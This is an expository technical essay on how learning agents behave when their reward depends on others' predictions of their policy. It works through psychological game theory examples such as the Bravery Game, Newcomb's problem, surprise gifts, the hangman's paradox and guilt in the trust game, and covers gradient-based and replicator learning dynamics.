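# Learning when an agent's reward depends on what others predict it will do

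## How predictions of an agent's policy enter its reward

In a psychological game, a player's payoff depends on what the players believe as well as on what they do. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) set out the theory, and economists have since used it to model guilt, disappointment, anger, reciprocity and the wish to be well thought of. Most of that work is about what players would do if they already understood the game. Learning the game by trial and error is harder because, if other people's expectations keep up with the player's behaviour, each change in behaviour also changes the rewards the player is learning from.

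*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) gives a simple example in which a traveller with an amount M in her wallet tips a taxi driver t when the driver expected τ. Her utility is (M − t) − θ·max(τ − t, 0), where θ measures how guilty she feels about letting the driver down. If θ is above 1, tipping less than τ adds more guilt than the money saved is worth to her, so she tips exactly τ. In traditional game theory, utility depends only on outcomes, so her best tip could not depend on what the driver expected.

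If she takes the same ride for years, drivers come to expect her usual tip. Any habitual tip then sustains itself, because the guilt of tipping less than drivers expect outweighs the money she saves. When τ equals t, she feels no guilt and keeps M − t, so her best habit is to tip nothing. But if she usually tips five, she will never discover this by comparing tips one ride at a time, because drivers still expect five the first time she tips less, and that ride feels worse than usual.

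### Policy, prediction and equilibrium

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, including the probabilities with which it randomises. A prediction, written q, is what a co-player expects the agent to do, and is also a probability distribution over the agent's actions. The reward r(a, q) depends on the action a and on the prediction, and the expected payoff is

u(π, q) = Σ π(a) r(a, q),

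with the sum running over actions. The agent controls the first argument and the co-player's expectations make up the second, even when the two happen to be equal. (Recording a prediction as one distribution is a simplification. Some psychological payoffs differ between certainty that someone will toss a coin and uncertainty about which of two things they have firmly decided to do.)

With one active player, a policy π is a psychological equilibrium if it maximises u(·, q) when q = π. This means every action the agent takes with positive probability must earn the highest reward available when everyone correctly expects π. To test this, we first fix the prediction and look for a better policy, and only then require the prediction to be correct.

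*Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) adapts the Bravery Game, an example from the 1989 paper. Bob can act boldly or timidly while Ann watches. If Ann expects him to be bold with probability q, Bob gets 2 − q for being bold and 3(1 − q) for being timid. The difference is 2q − 1, so boldness is better exactly when Ann thinks it more likely than not. There are three equilibria: Bob is surely bold, surely timid, or bold with probability ½. An ordinary decision problem with a single chooser can't have isolated solutions like these, because any mixture of two best actions is also a best choice. In the Bravery Game, changing the mixture changes Ann's expectation, which changes the rewards.

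A first-order belief is about what someone will do, like the driver's τ. A second-order belief is about someone else's first-order belief, and the traveller needs one because she can only guess at τ. Geanakoplos and colleagues let a player's payoff depend only on that player's own beliefs, so guilt had to depend on the traveller's guess about τ. Battigalli and Dufwenberg let the payoff depend directly on the other person's belief, and the player then averages over what that belief might be. Both versions produce the same best responses. The reward r(a, q) takes the second form.

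A psychological Nash equilibrium for several players is a profile of strategies and a profile of beliefs that meet two conditions. First, everyone's beliefs are correct at every level, so each player is certain of the others' strategies, certain that the others are certain, and so on. Second, no player can gain by switching strategy while those beliefs stay fixed. De Marco, Romaniello and Roviello (2025), in *On Guilt Aversion in Symmetric 2×2 Anti-Coordination Games*, restate these conditions with a "summary utility" w(σ, τ), the payoff from playing τ when everyone believes σ. This is u(π, q) with its arguments swapped. They apply it to Hawk–Dove, a game in which each player wants to be aggressive if the other will yield. When Bob is likely to yield, Ann has one best reply if she feels no guilt. If she is sensitive enough to guilt, she has three (always aggressive, never aggressive, and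 one particular mixture), and each is best when Bob expects it of her.

The 1989 paper proved that every finite psychological game has at least one psychological Nash equilibrium, provided the payoff functions are continuous in beliefs and strategies. The argument is close to Nash's own. For a given prediction q, the best responses form a convex set, and continuity stops that set from jumping as q varies. A fixed-point theorem then gives a policy that is a best response to itself. Without continuity, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose the first of two actions is better by 1 when q, its predicted probability, is at most ½, and worse by 1 otherwise. The agent then always takes the first action if q is at most ½ and never takes it if q is higher, so no prediction is correct.

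Even with continuity, stricter kinds of equilibrium may not exist. Geanakoplos and colleagues found continuous games with no equilibrium that survives small mistakes in play if the mistakes leave beliefs unchanged. Battigalli and Dufwenberg let beliefs change with the mistakes and showed that such an equilibrium then exists. So even in the static theory, it matters whether expectations change when play does.

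*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) computes equilibria directly, without any learning, in PRISM-games, a tool for checking properties of systems with several decision makers. The method goes through every combination of actions that the players could use with positive probability, and for each one solves a nonlinear program that sets beliefs equal to strategies. One example is the confidence game from the 1989 paper. Player 1 submits a proposal, which goes at random to player 2 or player 3. Player 3 always prefers to reject. Player 2 gets 1 for rejecting and, for accepting, six times the probability that player 2 thinks player 1 assigns to the proposal being accepted. In the three equilibria, player 2 accepts with probability 0, ⅓ or 1, and player 1's payoffs are 0, −8/9 and −1 respectively. Player 1 does worst when player 2 is certain to accept, because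 player 1's hopes are then highest and player 3 still rejects.

The method has limits. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions, and in games with several stages, Kwiatkowska and colleagues have to assume that each stage's rewards depend only on beliefs about play at that stage. The method also doesn't show which of the three equilibria, if any, a learner would reach.

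### Two gradients and Newcomb's problem

An equilibrium is a policy that nobody would want to leave with predictions fixed. The best policy overall, once predictions have caught up, is something else. It maximises

J(π) = u(π, π),

and the usual name for it is the performatively optimal policy. In the Bravery Game, if Bob is bold with probability p and Ann knows it, J = 3 − 4p + 2p². That comes to 3 for certain timidity, 1.5 for the even mixture and 1 for certain boldness. All three are equilibria, and certain boldness is the worst policy Bob could have.

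J depends on π in two places, so its slope has two parts. The direct gradient is the change in u when the policy moves and the prediction stays put. The total gradient adds the change that comes from the prediction moving too. With two actions, p for the probability of the first, and r₁ and r₂ for the two rewards, they are

direct gradient = r₁(q) − r₂(q), taken at q = p

total gradient = direct gradient + p·r₁′(p) + (1 − p)·r₂′(p),

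where the dashes mark derivatives with respect to the prediction. With more actions the chain rule gives the same split. If the rewards do not depend on q, the extra terms vanish and the two gradients agree, which is why ordinary decision problems never force anyone to tell them apart. For the Bravery Game the direct gradient is 2p − 1 and the total gradient is 4p − 4. Anywhere between ½ and 1 they have opposite signs.

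Newcomb's problem separates them completely. As Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, describe it, you may take a closed box, or the closed box and a second one as well. Before you choose, an algorithm deduces your choice and fills the boxes accordingly. Let the second box always hold 5, and let the closed box hold 10 with probability q, the predicted chance that you take only the closed box. Then

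r(one box) = 10q and r(two boxes) = 5 + 10q.

If you take one box with probability p, and the predicted probability is q, your expected payoff is u(p, q) = 10q + 5(1 − p). The direct gradient is −5 at every p, because leaving the second box behind reduces your payoff by 5 whatever the prediction. Following this gradient leads to the only psychological equilibrium, p = 0, where the prediction is also 0 and the payoff is 5.

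When q equals p, the payoff is J = 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. The prediction contributes +10 to the gradient, making the total +5. Following the gradient leads to p = 1 and a payoff of 10.

The two gradients match the two traditional arguments. The first is that taking both boxes is better whatever the algorithm has predicted. The second is that people whom the algorithm expects to take one box leave richer. Wolpert and Benford trace the conflict to different assumptions about the probabilistic link between the choice and the prediction. In the notation used here, q is fixed in the first argument and a function of p in the second. If the prediction moves by only a fraction k of any change in p, the slope of the payoff is 10k − 5, so one-boxing is the better policy only when k is above ½.

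It also matters that the algorithm predicts the agent's policy rather than each choice drawn from it. If the algorithm could foresee each choice, the closed box would be full exactly when the agent took it alone. One-boxing would then always give a reward of 10, and two-boxing a reward of 5. Because these rewards are fixed, any competent learner would find the better option. The difficulty arises because a prediction of the policy is the same whichever choice the agent's randomisation produces.

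Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, treats Newcomb's problem as an instance of a result game theorists already knew, that giving a player an extra option, even a dominant one, can make that player worse off. The extra option hurts the player because it changes what God, who plays the predictor, expects him to do. In the example above, a player who could only take the closed box would get 10, and adding the option of taking both boxes lowers the equilibrium payoff to 5. Geanakoplos reads the hangman's paradox the same way. An executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner cannot do so at all, because he cannot commit in advance to a random schedule and the prisoner takes into account that he may change his mind. Ordinary Nash analysis cannot express either case, because the payoffs depend on beliefs.

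This reading explains why two-boxing is the equilibrium even though it isn't the best policy to have. A player who could commit to a policy would always one-box (p = 1). Whether a learner ends up always two-boxing (p = 0) or always one-boxing depends on which gradient its updates follow.

### Which gradient a learning rule follows

The cases below use a few standard learning rules. The table describes each rule for a repeated choice in which the agent does not observe q.

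| Rule | What happens at each step | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | The agent puts all probability on the action with the highest r(a, q) | Direct, in a single jump |
| Fictitious play | Each player best-responds to the average of the others' past actions; here q is the average of the agent's own | Direct |
| Softmax | π(a) becomes proportional to exp(r(a, q)/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of randomness | Direct, with some noise |
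| Replicator dynamics | π(a) grows at the rate r(a, q) − u(π, q) | Direct |
| Q-learning | The agent moves a running estimate Q(a) towards each reward received and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate | Direct, through estimates that may be out of date |
| Policy gradient | The agent shifts its policy along r·∇log π(a) for the sampled action a | Direct |
| Comparison of whole policies | The agent runs two nearby policies until predictions catch up, then moves towards the one that earned more | Total |

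The first four follow the direct gradient by construction, because they compare actions at the same q. Q-learning does roughly the same from samples, but its estimates of Q(one box) and Q(two boxes) may come from times with different predictions.

The standard policy gradient update, REINFORCE, follows only the direct gradient, although people usually describe policy gradient as climbing the expected reward, which here is J. The update multiplies each reward by the derivative of log π(a) without differentiating the reward itself, so its average over actions is Σ r(a, q)·∇π(a). Its derivation assumes that the reward function stays the same as the policy changes. That assumption is false when q tracks π, and the update then omits the prediction's contribution, Σ π(a)·∇r(a, q).

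Suppose a policy-gradient learner in Newcomb's problem starts at p = 0.9 and the predictor reads its policy. The reward is 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing. At p = 0.8 the rewards are 8 and 13. Two-boxing has an advantage of 5 in every batch of data, but the average reward falls from 9.5 to 9 and eventually to 5, even though the learner's estimates are accurate at every step. To get the total gradient, the learner must either differentiate through a model of the predictor or compare whole policies, as in the table's last row. Comparing policies is slow because each comparison has to wait for predictions to settle, but it doesn't require knowing how the predictor works.

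### Three kinds of tracking

How q tracks π matters as much as the learning rule. The predictor may read the policy, so that q = π immediately, or it may average the agent's past actions. It may also learn with a lag, for example by moving q a fixed fraction η of the way towards each new action, so that q becomes q + η(1 − q) after the agent one-boxes and q − ηq after it two-boxes.

Under averaging and lagged learning, unlike reading the policy, the prediction q is a fixed function of past events. One can therefore include q in the state, the information on which a reinforcement learner bases its choices, along with the number of rounds so far in the case of averaging. The reward r(a, q) is then a fixed function of state and action, and the next q depends on the current state and action by a fixed rule. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the standard guarantees for such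 processes apply again. The learner values an action's effect on later predictions as it would any other consequence.

With the lagged predictor, this can reverse the answer to Newcomb's problem. Let the agent discount rewards by a factor γ per round. Taking one box costs 5 now. Compared with taking two, it raises the next prediction by η, and the difference then fades by a factor 1 − η each round. The total gain is 10ηγ/(1 − γ(1 − η)), which exceeds 5 when

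η > (1 − γ)/γ.

An agent with γ = 0.95 should one-box if the predictor closes more than about 5 per cent of the gap each round. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 11 per cent, and with γ at ½ or below no lagged predictor adjusts fast enough to make one-boxing worthwhile. The agent one-boxes to maintain its reputation, which doesn't require an unusual decision theory.

If the predictor instead averages the agent's past actions, each new action has less weight as the record grows. Suppose the agent plays T rounds and does not discount. One-boxing in round t raises the prediction by about 1/s in each later round s, which adds about 10·ln(T/t) to the agent's total later reward. This exceeds the immediate gain of 5 from two-boxing until t reaches about 61 per cent of T, so the best plan is to one-box for about the first three fifths of the game and two-box after that.

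None of this works when the predictor reads the policy, because the prediction then depends on the agent's action probabilities. Two agents with the same history can therefore get different rewards for the same action. Adding π to the state does not help, because the agent's actions do not change π; only its learning updates do. The only way to recover a fixed problem is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single action with reward J(π), which amounts to comparing whole policies again. So a value-based learner, which ranks actions by estimated reward, is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. At best it can settle on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are all optimal given that the agent follows it. Repeatedly retraining a policy on the data it produces raises the same problem, and the corresponding resting point is called a performatively stable policy.

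### What convergence means, and what is known

"The learner converges" can mean two things. Last-iterate convergence means that the policy approaches a limit. Average convergence means only that the policy's average over time does, while the policy itself may cycle forever. Average convergence is often good enough in ordinary games, but it can mislead when rewards depend on beliefs. Suppose Bob in the Bravery Game alternates between being bold with certainty and being timid with certainty, and Ann reads his policy each time. His average policy is the even mixture, which is an equilibrium and would earn him 1.5, but he never plays it. His actual payoffs alternate between 1 and 3 and average 2.

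Whether the learner can cycle depends on whether the direct gradient is the gradient of some function. With two actions it always is. If q always equals p and the steps are small, the learner climbs the function Φ(p) whose derivative is r₁(p) − r₂(p), so it cannot cycle. In the Bravery Game Φ = p² − p, so a learner that starts above ½ moves steadily to boldness while its payoff falls from at most 1.5 to 1. It converges, in the strong sense, to the worst policy available. Large steps or lagging predictions can still make the learner overshoot.

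With three or more actions, there may be no such function. One exists if predicting b always changes the reward for a by as much as predicting a changes the reward for b, but few games are that symmetrical. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) likewise finds that, in populations where selection depends on how common each type is, the dynamics exactly match optimisation only in narrow classes of games, such as potential games. In other games, the dynamics may circulate, recur or mix chaotically.

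No published theorem appears to state when learning converges in psychological games as such. In 2009 Battigalli and Dufwenberg named learning as a direction for future work and identified the main obstacle. Players in an ordinary game can form correct beliefs about one another's actions by watching them, but in a psychological game they would also have to learn one another's beliefs, which usually stay hidden even after the game ends. For example, a traveller who overestimates how much drivers expect as a tip may overtip for years because no driver tells her.

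That paper suggested a weaker requirement, that beliefs fit what players observe. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) did this by extending self-confirming equilibrium to psychological games for the first time. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given beliefs that are consistent with everything they observe but may be wrong about what they don't. The paper recommends the concept for stable patterns of behaviour under recurrent play. It describes where learning could settle, but this does not prove that learning gets there. The obstacle is also smaller for an artificial learner whose reward arrives as a number. That number already reflects the co-player's actual prediction, q, so the learner can respond to q without forming a belief about it. It still has to learn while q changes.

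*Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) studies a related kind of reward. It models evolution in the Snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an added psychological payoff that rewards players for matching their beliefs to their own actions and to what others do and believe. Players express these beliefs, which evolve as a trait alongside behaviour, but the beliefs are not forecasts of anyone's policy.

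*Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2022) proves that beliefs and strategies converge together with probability 1, provided that the strategies would converge if the beliefs were held fixed. The limit may not be the equilibrium that fully informed players would reach. The beliefs are about an unknown feature of the payoffs that the players' actions do not change, such as how strongly demand responds to price. The proof relies on the fact that Bayesian beliefs about a fixed quantity converge in the long run. The theorem does not carry over to predictions of a policy that is still learning, because the policy being predicted keeps changing.

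## A gift-giver who wants to surprise

One of the examples that Geanakoplos and colleagues gave in 1989 has a single active player. She can send flowers or chocolates to someone who likes both, and she enjoys sending whichever gift he doesn't expect. Let q be the probability he puts on flowers. A simple way to write her reward is as the probability he had put on the other gift:

r(flowers) = 1 − q and r(chocolates) = q.

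No pure policy is an equilibrium. If she always sends flowers and he knows it, then q = 1, so flowers earn 0 and chocolates would earn 1. If she always sends chocolates and he knows it, then q = 0, so chocolates earn 0 and flowers would earn 1. A mixture can be an equilibrium only if both gifts earn the same, which requires 1 − q = q, or q = ½. So the only equilibrium is to send each gift half the time, which earns her ½.

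Fixed payoffs for one active player cannot produce this result, because her expected payoff would then be linear in p, the probability that she sends flowers, and some pure policy would always be among the best. Adding private information doesn't produce it either. In a Bayesian game, the standard model of players who are unsure of one another's circumstances, payoffs can depend on a hidden state. But as *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) points out, those states do not include the players' strategies, so the model cannot represent a player who wants to do whatever her opponent thinks she won't.

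People can behave like this without any taste for surprise. In a game that Battigalli and Dufwenberg use to explain reciprocity, the first player can stop or hand the decision to a second player, who then either takes 9 and leaves him 1 ("take") or takes 1 and leaves him 9 ("give"). She likes to repay kindness with kindness. She would rather give if he expected her to take, because handing over the decision was then generous, and would rather take if he expected her to give, because it was then selfish. If θ is the weight she puts on reciprocity, she prefers to give when the probability he assigned to "take" exceeds ½ + 1/(4θ). When θ is above ½, she would want to depart from any deterministic plan that he anticipated.

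### When the equilibrium is also the best policy

When q equals p, the payoff is J = 2p(1 − p), the direct gradient is 1 − 2p, and the total gradient is twice that. The two gradients therefore agree in sign, whereas in the Bravery Game and Newcomb's problem they can have opposite signs. Both are zero at p = ½, so the equilibrium is also the performatively optimal policy.

This agreement depends on the gifts being symmetric. If chocolates cost c more than flowers, the equilibrium probability of sending flowers is p = ½ + c/2, but the best policy is p = ½ + c/4. At c = 0.4 she settles on flowers 70 per cent of the time and earns 0.30, but she would earn 0.32 by sending them 60 per cent of the time. At c = 1 she always sends flowers, so her gift is never a surprise. Ruffle's *Gift giving with emotions* combines surprise with disappointment, embarrassment and pride, and finds that the equilibrium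 may be to give, not to give, or only to mix between the two, depending on beliefs and the cost of the gift.

As in any psychological game, the equilibrium can also disappear if her reward jumps as q varies. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) lets beliefs come in a few distinct levels, and includes an example about a man who would postpone proposing if his partner expected it. If the recipient could only expect flowers or expect chocolates, with nothing in between, one gift would be strictly better at every q, so the even mixture would no longer be an equilibrium.

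### Three ways of predicting the gift

Whether a learner reaches the even mixture depends heavily on how the recipient forms his expectation. If he expects whatever he got last time, a best-response learner alternates between flowers and chocolates forever. She surprises him every time and gets a reward of 1 per gift, twice the equilibrium reward.

Now suppose he averages all her past gifts, which makes her learning rule fictitious play. When the record is balanced, either gift earns ½. When one gift is ahead by one, she sends the other and restores the balance. The frequencies therefore approach one half, but she never stops switching. After an odd number n of gifts, the rarer one earns ½ + 1/(2n), so the extra reward from each surprise shrinks as the record grows. Over a thousand gifts, she earns about 2 more than the 500 she would get by tossing a coin. If the record started with a hundred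 bouquets, she would send a hundred boxes of chocolates in a row before she began to switch.

Looking further ahead would not help her against the averaging recipient. To set up a bigger surprise, she would first have to make the record more lopsided by sending the gift he expects. She would lose more by doing this than she would gain from the later surprises, because the same imbalance shifts his average less in a longer record.

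A recipient who moves q a fixed fraction η of the way towards each new gift falls between these two cases. A gift-giver who best-responds to q ends up strictly alternating between the two gifts and earns 1/(2 − η) per gift, which is about 0.53 when η is 0.1 and rises to 1 when η is 1.

A recipient who reads her policy is much harder to surprise. Any pure policy earns 0, and so does alternation, because he knows the rule and can tell which gift is due. If she is a best-response learner, she calculates each time that the other gift would earn 1 and switches to it, but she earns 0 because he has already predicted the switch. The puzzle Death in Damascus, about a man whom Death awaits in whichever city he picks, has the same structure. Her best policy is to mix the two gifts evenly, which earns ½. The table gives her long-run average reward per gift.

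| Policy | He expects the last gift again | He averages past gifts | He reads the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send flowers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The coin earns ½ in every column because its reward does not depend on q. Alternation has the same frequencies as the coin, but only a recipient who predicts from frequencies alone treats the two alike. So we can't tell whether a learner has learned to be unpredictable just from its average behaviour converging to the equilibrium.

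The recipient's reading of the policy also has to be up to date. If it is one update old, best response earns 1 per gift again. A softmax learner, which randomises more at higher temperatures T, responds less sharply. Near the even mixture, a change in q moves its policy in the opposite direction by 1/(2T) times as much. If T is above ½, each swing is smaller than the last and the policy converges to the even mixture. If T is below ½, the swings grow into a lasting cycle. At T = ¼, the learner ends up alternating between sending flowers about 98 per cent and about 2 per cent of the time.

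### Smooth learning with a lag

Learning in small steps removes the jumps. Under replicator dynamics, with a recipient whose prediction closes the gap at rate κ, the equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = κ(p − q).

To see what happens near the equilibrium, write x = p − ½ and y = q − ½. Since p(1 − p) is close to ¼ there, the equations become

dx/dt = −y/2 and dy/dt = κ(x − y).

Solutions of the form e^(λt) require λ² + κλ + κ/2 = 0, so

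λ = (−κ ± √(κ² − 2κ))/2.

For every positive κ, both roots have negative real parts, so a path that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. When κ is below 2, the roots are complex and the path spirals in, with the policy overshooting and the prediction lagging behind it. At κ = 0.1, a full cycle takes about 29 units of time, and each swing is about a quarter the size of the one in the previous cycle. Some lag speeds up convergence. The distance to equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about 1 when κ = 2, compared with ½ when the recipient reads the policy instantly.

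Every path that starts with p strictly between 0 and 1 converges to the even mixture. To see this, let F(p) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = ½ and grows without limit as p nears 0 or 1. The quantity (q − ½)² + κF(p) changes at the rate −2κ(q − ½)², so it never rises, and it can stop falling only if q stays at ½, which requires p to be ½ as well.

F changes at exactly the rate u − ½, the learner's payoff minus a coin-tosser's, so its total change is how much more or less the learner earns than a coin-tosser. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 and converges therefore earns about 0.51 less in total than a coin-tosser, however fast the recipient adjusts. The best-response learner gained from a lagging recipient because it jumped before he could adjust, whereas replicator dynamics is too gradual to do this.

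### A fixed delay

A recipient may instead work from old information, expecting now exactly what the policy was τ units of time ago. Then q(t) = p(t − τ), and near the equilibrium

dx/dt = −½·x(t − τ).

Substituting e^(λt) again gives λ + ½e^(−λτ) = 0. The equilibrium loses stability when a root first reaches the imaginary axis, so we set λ = iω. The real part then requires cos ωτ = 0, and the imaginary part requires ω = ½ sin ωτ. The smallest delay that satisfies both has ωτ = π/2 and ω = ½, so τ = π. The swings die away if the delay is shorter than π and grow if it is longer.

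This agrees with a general result for two-strategy games. In *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017) study large populations in which payoffs arrive late. A Hopf bifurcation is the point at which an equilibrium loses stability and a cycle appears around it. Their formula for the critical delay gives π for the gift game, and they prove that the cycle is stable, so nearby paths converge to it. Near the threshold, their formula for the cycle's size reduces to √((τ − π)/π). When the delay is 1 per cent above π, p swings by about 0.1 on either side of ½, and when it is 10 per cent above, p swings by about 0.3.

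Around a full cycle F returns to its starting value, so the average reward is exactly ½. The average of p is ½ too. The learner's averages thus match the equilibrium perfectly, while the policy itself never settles. (With three actions, learning can cycle without any delay.)

Averaging and delay both leave the recipient out of date, yet only delay causes cycles. The lagged rule dq/dt = κ(p − q) amounts to a weighted average of all past policies, with weights that fall off exponentially. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues show that exponential delays never produce a Hopf bifurcation, however long they are on average. They also analyse delays made up of several exponential stages in succession, and delays spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Their formulas give these thresholds for the gift game:

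| How old the recipient's information is | Mean delay at which cycling starts |
|---|---|
| Exponentially distributed | Never |
| Two exponential stages | 8.0 |
| Three exponential stages | 5.3 |
| Spread evenly from zero to a maximum | 4.9 |
| Ten exponential stages | 3.6 |
| One fixed age | 3.1 |

Recent information steadies the learner even when the recipient mixes it with much older information. In another of their cases, some payoffs arrive at once and the rest after a fixed delay. If at least half arrive at once, the equilibrium is stable however long the delay is. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) reports a similar condition in a model of cooperation, in which delay can start a cycle only if the delayed influence is strong enough relative to the immediate one.

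A learner that moves α times as fast starts to cycle at a delay of π/α. Slowing the learner down can therefore restore convergence when nobody can make the predictions more current.

### The hangman's paradox

The gift-giver can keep revising her policy without harm, because at the even mixture she has no reason to prefer either gift. In the hangman's paradox, by contrast, an executioner who must hang a prisoner on some day of the week wants to surprise him as much as possible. The executioner always fails, in Geanakoplos's reading, because nothing commits him to a randomly drawn schedule.

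Working backwards from the last day shows why. Surprise is measured as 1 − h, where h is the probability that the prisoner, if still alive that morning, assigns to being hanged that day. On Friday h is 1, so waiting until then earns nothing. On Thursday, hanging him earns 1 − h and waiting earns 0. If h were below 1, the executioner would certainly hang him on Thursday, and h would be wrong. The only correct prediction is h = 1, so Thursday earns nothing either. The same reasoning applies to Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday, so the executioner hangs the prisoner on Monday, as the prisoner expected.

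If the executioner could commit to a lottery, he would do much better. With two days left, the best lottery gives each day an equal chance and earns ¼ on average. With five days, the best one gives Monday to Friday chances of about 26, 23, 19, 16 and 16 per cent and earns 0.55. But he would abandon it on the first morning, because hanging the prisoner on Monday would earn 0.74, while continuing with the lottery is worth only 0.48. The prisoner knows this, and so doesn't believe the executioner will follow the lottery.

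*The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics* (Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla, 2008) reaches a less bleak answer by modelling the classroom version of the puzzle as an ordinary game, in which the students choose each day whether to "anticipate" an exam. In one version with two days, a false alarm ends the game, so the students miss the outcome they most want, an exam they anticipated. If a surprise exam is worth 1 to the teacher, an anticipated exam −1 and a false alarm 0, with the opposite values for the students, then the teacher holds the exam on the first day with probability ⅓ and the students anticipate it that day with probability ⅔. A surprise therefore happens one time in nine.

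Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla claim that surprise is possible in all four of their versions, but the payoffs they assume do not support this in one of them. In that version, the teacher must hold an exam by the second day, and a false alarm on the first day has no consequences. The students can then anticipate an exam every day without penalty, so the teacher never surprises them. Surprise remains possible in the other version because a false alarm carries a penalty. In Geanakoplos's reading, the prisoner faces no such penalty, since he only holds a belief.

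For a learner, the two-day hangman's problem is the gift game without the reward for chocolates. Hanging on the first day earns 1 − q, where q is the prisoner's prediction of p, the probability of a first-day hanging. Hanging on the second day earns 0. Once predictions have caught up, the payoff is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. But the direct gradient is 1 − q, which stays positive until the prisoner is certain of a first-day hanging. Suppose the prisoner reads the policy of a replicator learner that starts at p = 0.1. The learner's payoff climbs from 0.09 to 0.25 as p rises to ½, then falls towards 0 as p rises further. Each update can change the schedule, so a learner that never stops updating cannot commit to one, just as the executioner cannot.

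Freezing the policy at ½ or following the total gradient would earn the 0.25. If the prisoners instead form their expectations from the record of past executions, a patient executioner has a reason to keep randomising, because each first-day hanging makes the next one less surprising. Even responding less sharply to differences in reward helps. A softmax learner with temperature 1 settles at about p = 0.6 and earns 0.24, close to the best possible. At temperature 0.1, it picks the better-looking day more reliably, settles at about 0.84 and earns only 0.14.

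## A trustee who dislikes letting others down

The gift-giver prefers whichever gift the recipient doesn't expect. Guilt has the opposite effect, making an action more attractive the more someone else is counting on it. Economists usually study guilt in the trust game, in which a trustor first decides whether to trust a trustee. In the version in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, each gets 5 if he doesn't. If he does, the trustee can either share, which gives them 10 each, or grab, which gives her 14 and him nothing. A selfish trustee would grab, so a trustor who foresees this doesn't trust her, and both get 5 instead of 10.

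### Guilt and the belief it requires

In 2007 Battigalli and Dufwenberg proposed a model of "simple guilt", in which player i's utility is

uᵢ = πᵢ − θ·max(E[πⱼ] − πⱼ, 0).

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the players' material payoffs, and E[πⱼ] is what player j expected to get before play began. The same formula applies to the taxi tip.

Let q be the probability that the trustor puts on sharing. If he planned to trust her, he expected to get 10q. Sharing gives him 10, which is at least what he expected, so the trustee feels no guilt and gets 10. Grabbing leaves him 10q short, so she gets 14 − 10θq. Her advantage from sharing is therefore

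10 − (14 − 10θq) = −4 + 10θq.

Like the traveller in the taxi, the trustee needs a second-order belief, which is her estimate of q after learning that he trusted her. Only the average of this belief matters here, because guilt is proportional to the shortfall. A trustee who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 acts as if it were 0.5. An artificial agent trained with guilt as part of its reward may not need a second-order belief if the designer computes the guilt.

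Her estimate also depends on what she thinks the trustor had planned. If he had thought he was only 50 per cent likely to trust her, he expected 2.5 + 5q, which is more than 10q when q is below ½ and less when q is above it. This is why Battigalli and colleagues treat plans as separate from actions. The calculations below assume that he planned to do what he did and that her estimate of q is correct.

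### The dividing point

With θ = 1, sharing is better for the trustee when q is above 0.4 and worse when q is below it. There are therefore three equilibria: she always grabs, always shares, or shares with probability 0.4. For other values of θ above 0.4, the sharing probability in the middle equilibrium is 0.4/θ. If θ is below 0.4, it disappears and she always grabs.

The middle equilibrium is unstable. Suppose for now that the trustor always trusts her and reads her policy, and that she learns by replicator dynamics. With p for the probability that she shares and θ = 1,

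dp/dt = p(1 − p)(10p − 4).

Near p = 0.4, a small deviation grows at the rate 0.24 × 10 = 2.4. A trustee who starts at 0.39 ends up always grabbing, while one who starts at 0.41 ends up always sharing. Learning almost never settles at this middle equilibrium, but it separates the starting points that lead to each of the other two.

A lagging prediction doesn't change this. If q closes the gap at rate κ, then near the middle equilibrium the deviations x in the policy and y in the prediction follow

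dx/dt = 2.4y and dy/dt = κ(x − y),

and the growth rates solve λ² + κλ − 2.4κ = 0. One root is positive and the other negative for every positive κ, so the point stays unstable. The trustee can't cycle either, because a higher prediction encourages sharing and more sharing raises the prediction. But the lag does mean that the outcome depends on both starting values. With κ = 1, a policy that starts 0.1 below the dividing point still reaches full sharing if the prediction starts more than about 0.09 above it.

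Randomness can remove one of the stable outcomes. For a softmax learner with θ = 1 whom the trustor always trusts, the grabbing outcome disappears at temperatures above about 1.45, because the learner shares by accident often enough to push the prediction past the dividing point. At temperature 1.5, it ends up sharing about 98 per cent of the time wherever it starts. With θ = 0.5, the dividing point is 0.8, and accidental grabbing instead removes the sharing outcome at temperatures above about 0.26.

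### When the trustor stops trusting

A trustor who cares only about his own expected payoff trusts when 10q is at least 5, so q must be at least 0.5. The table shows what happens from different starting predictions if the trustee best-responds and the prediction moves gradually towards what the trustor sees her do.

| Starting prediction | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | No trust; she would grab | No trust; she would grab |
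| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | No trust, although she would share | No trust; she would grab |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | Trust lasts and she always shares | He trusts at first, then stops |
| Above 0.8 | Trust lasts and she always shares | Trust lasts and she always shares |

With θ = 1, predictions between 0.4 and 0.5 are too low, but nothing corrects them. The trustee would share if the truster trusted her, and he would get 10. But he expects trusting to be worth between 4 and 5, so he takes the certain 5 and never learns that she would have shared.

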